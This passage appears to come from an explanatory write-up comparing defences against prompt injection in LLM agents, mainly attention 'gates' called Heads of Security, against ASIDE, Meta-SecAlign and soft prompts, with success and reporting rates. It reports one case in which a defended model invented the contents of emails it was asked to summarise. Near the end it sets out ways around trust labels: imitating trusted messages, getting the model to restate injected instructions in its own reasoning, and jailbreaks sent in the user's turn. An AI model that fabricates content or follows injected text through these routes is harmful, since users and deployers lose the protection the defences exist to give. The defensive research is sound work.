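The gates also made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to warn the user. In a test where the model had to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, it reported 11.0% of those instructions without a defence and 3.1% with Heads of Security. When Shilov and colleagues kept only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, the model reported 28.2%. A deployer who wants the agent to report injected instructions might therefore want different gates from one who only wants it to continue its task.

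ASIDE did badly in the same experiments. With it, GPT-OSS-20B completed only 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks, mostly because the model stopped calling tools correctly. In one case, when asked to summarise two emails, it invented the contents of both. Zverev and colleagues had designed ASIDE for single exchanges, and Shilov and colleagues had to adapt it to a reasoning model, so some of the damage may come from the adaptation. Shilov and colleagues describe Heads of Security as more robust than ASIDE to adaptive attacks, but they report adaptive results only for Heads of Security, Meta-SecAlign and the undefended models.

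### An indirect comparison with prefixes

Shilov and colleagues ran no soft prompt or prefix-tuning baseline, so their results are only indirect evidence that reweighting content works better than adding to it. The DefensiveTokens results come from other models and a different gradient-based attack, so the two sets of success rates aren't comparable.

The number of trained parameters is unlikely to explain any difference between soft prompts and Heads of Security. Five soft-prompt vectors for GPT-OSS-20B would contain 14,400 numbers, and Heads of Security trains 18,432 on that model. Chen and colleagues found that a preference loss made their soft prompts worse at ordinary tasks, and suggested that it is too hard a goal for a few vectors. Heads of Security uses such a loss with a similar number of parameters, so what the parameters can change may matter more than their number.

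The comparison with Meta-SecAlign complicates this explanation. Its LoRA changes the query matrices, so it can also alter the ratio of attention between the user's instruction and a document, yet the black-box attacks usually succeeded against it. With the LoRA, the model must infer which text is untrusted from the role markers and the text itself, and an attacker can imitate a trusted message. The gates instead receive the label directly from the software. Shilov and colleagues applied the classifiers of Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell to GPT-OSS-20B and found that, with the gates, the classifiers identified tool output from the model's internal vectors much more accurately, and injected text looked less like a user's message. The reliable labels may therefore matter as much as the reweighting. Training a soft prompt on the same data and attacking it with the same budget would allow a direct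 comparison with prefixes, and combining a soft prompt with ASIDE's rotation would help to isolate the effect of the labels.

Even when the labels are protected, an attacker may have two ways around them. The model's own output counts as trusted, so if the model repeats an injected instruction while reasoning, the copy is labelled trusted. Trusted tokens that attend to a document can also carry some of its content into higher layers. Shilov and colleagues don't test either route, but both follow from how the labels work.

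A deployer also needs control of the attention code to install gates, because placing vectors in the input or the KV cache isn't enough. Like a prefix, the gates don't apply directly to layers that compress earlier text into a summary, although Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters worked on a model made mostly of such layers.

Software outside the model has to supply the labels, and sometimes no label is right. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following the instructions on its web page, the agent must obey some of the text that the software would normally label as untrusted. Jailbreaks are a bigger problem because they can come in the user's message, which the software labels as trusted. This happens when a pupil poses as a teacher to get an essay from the homework tutor.
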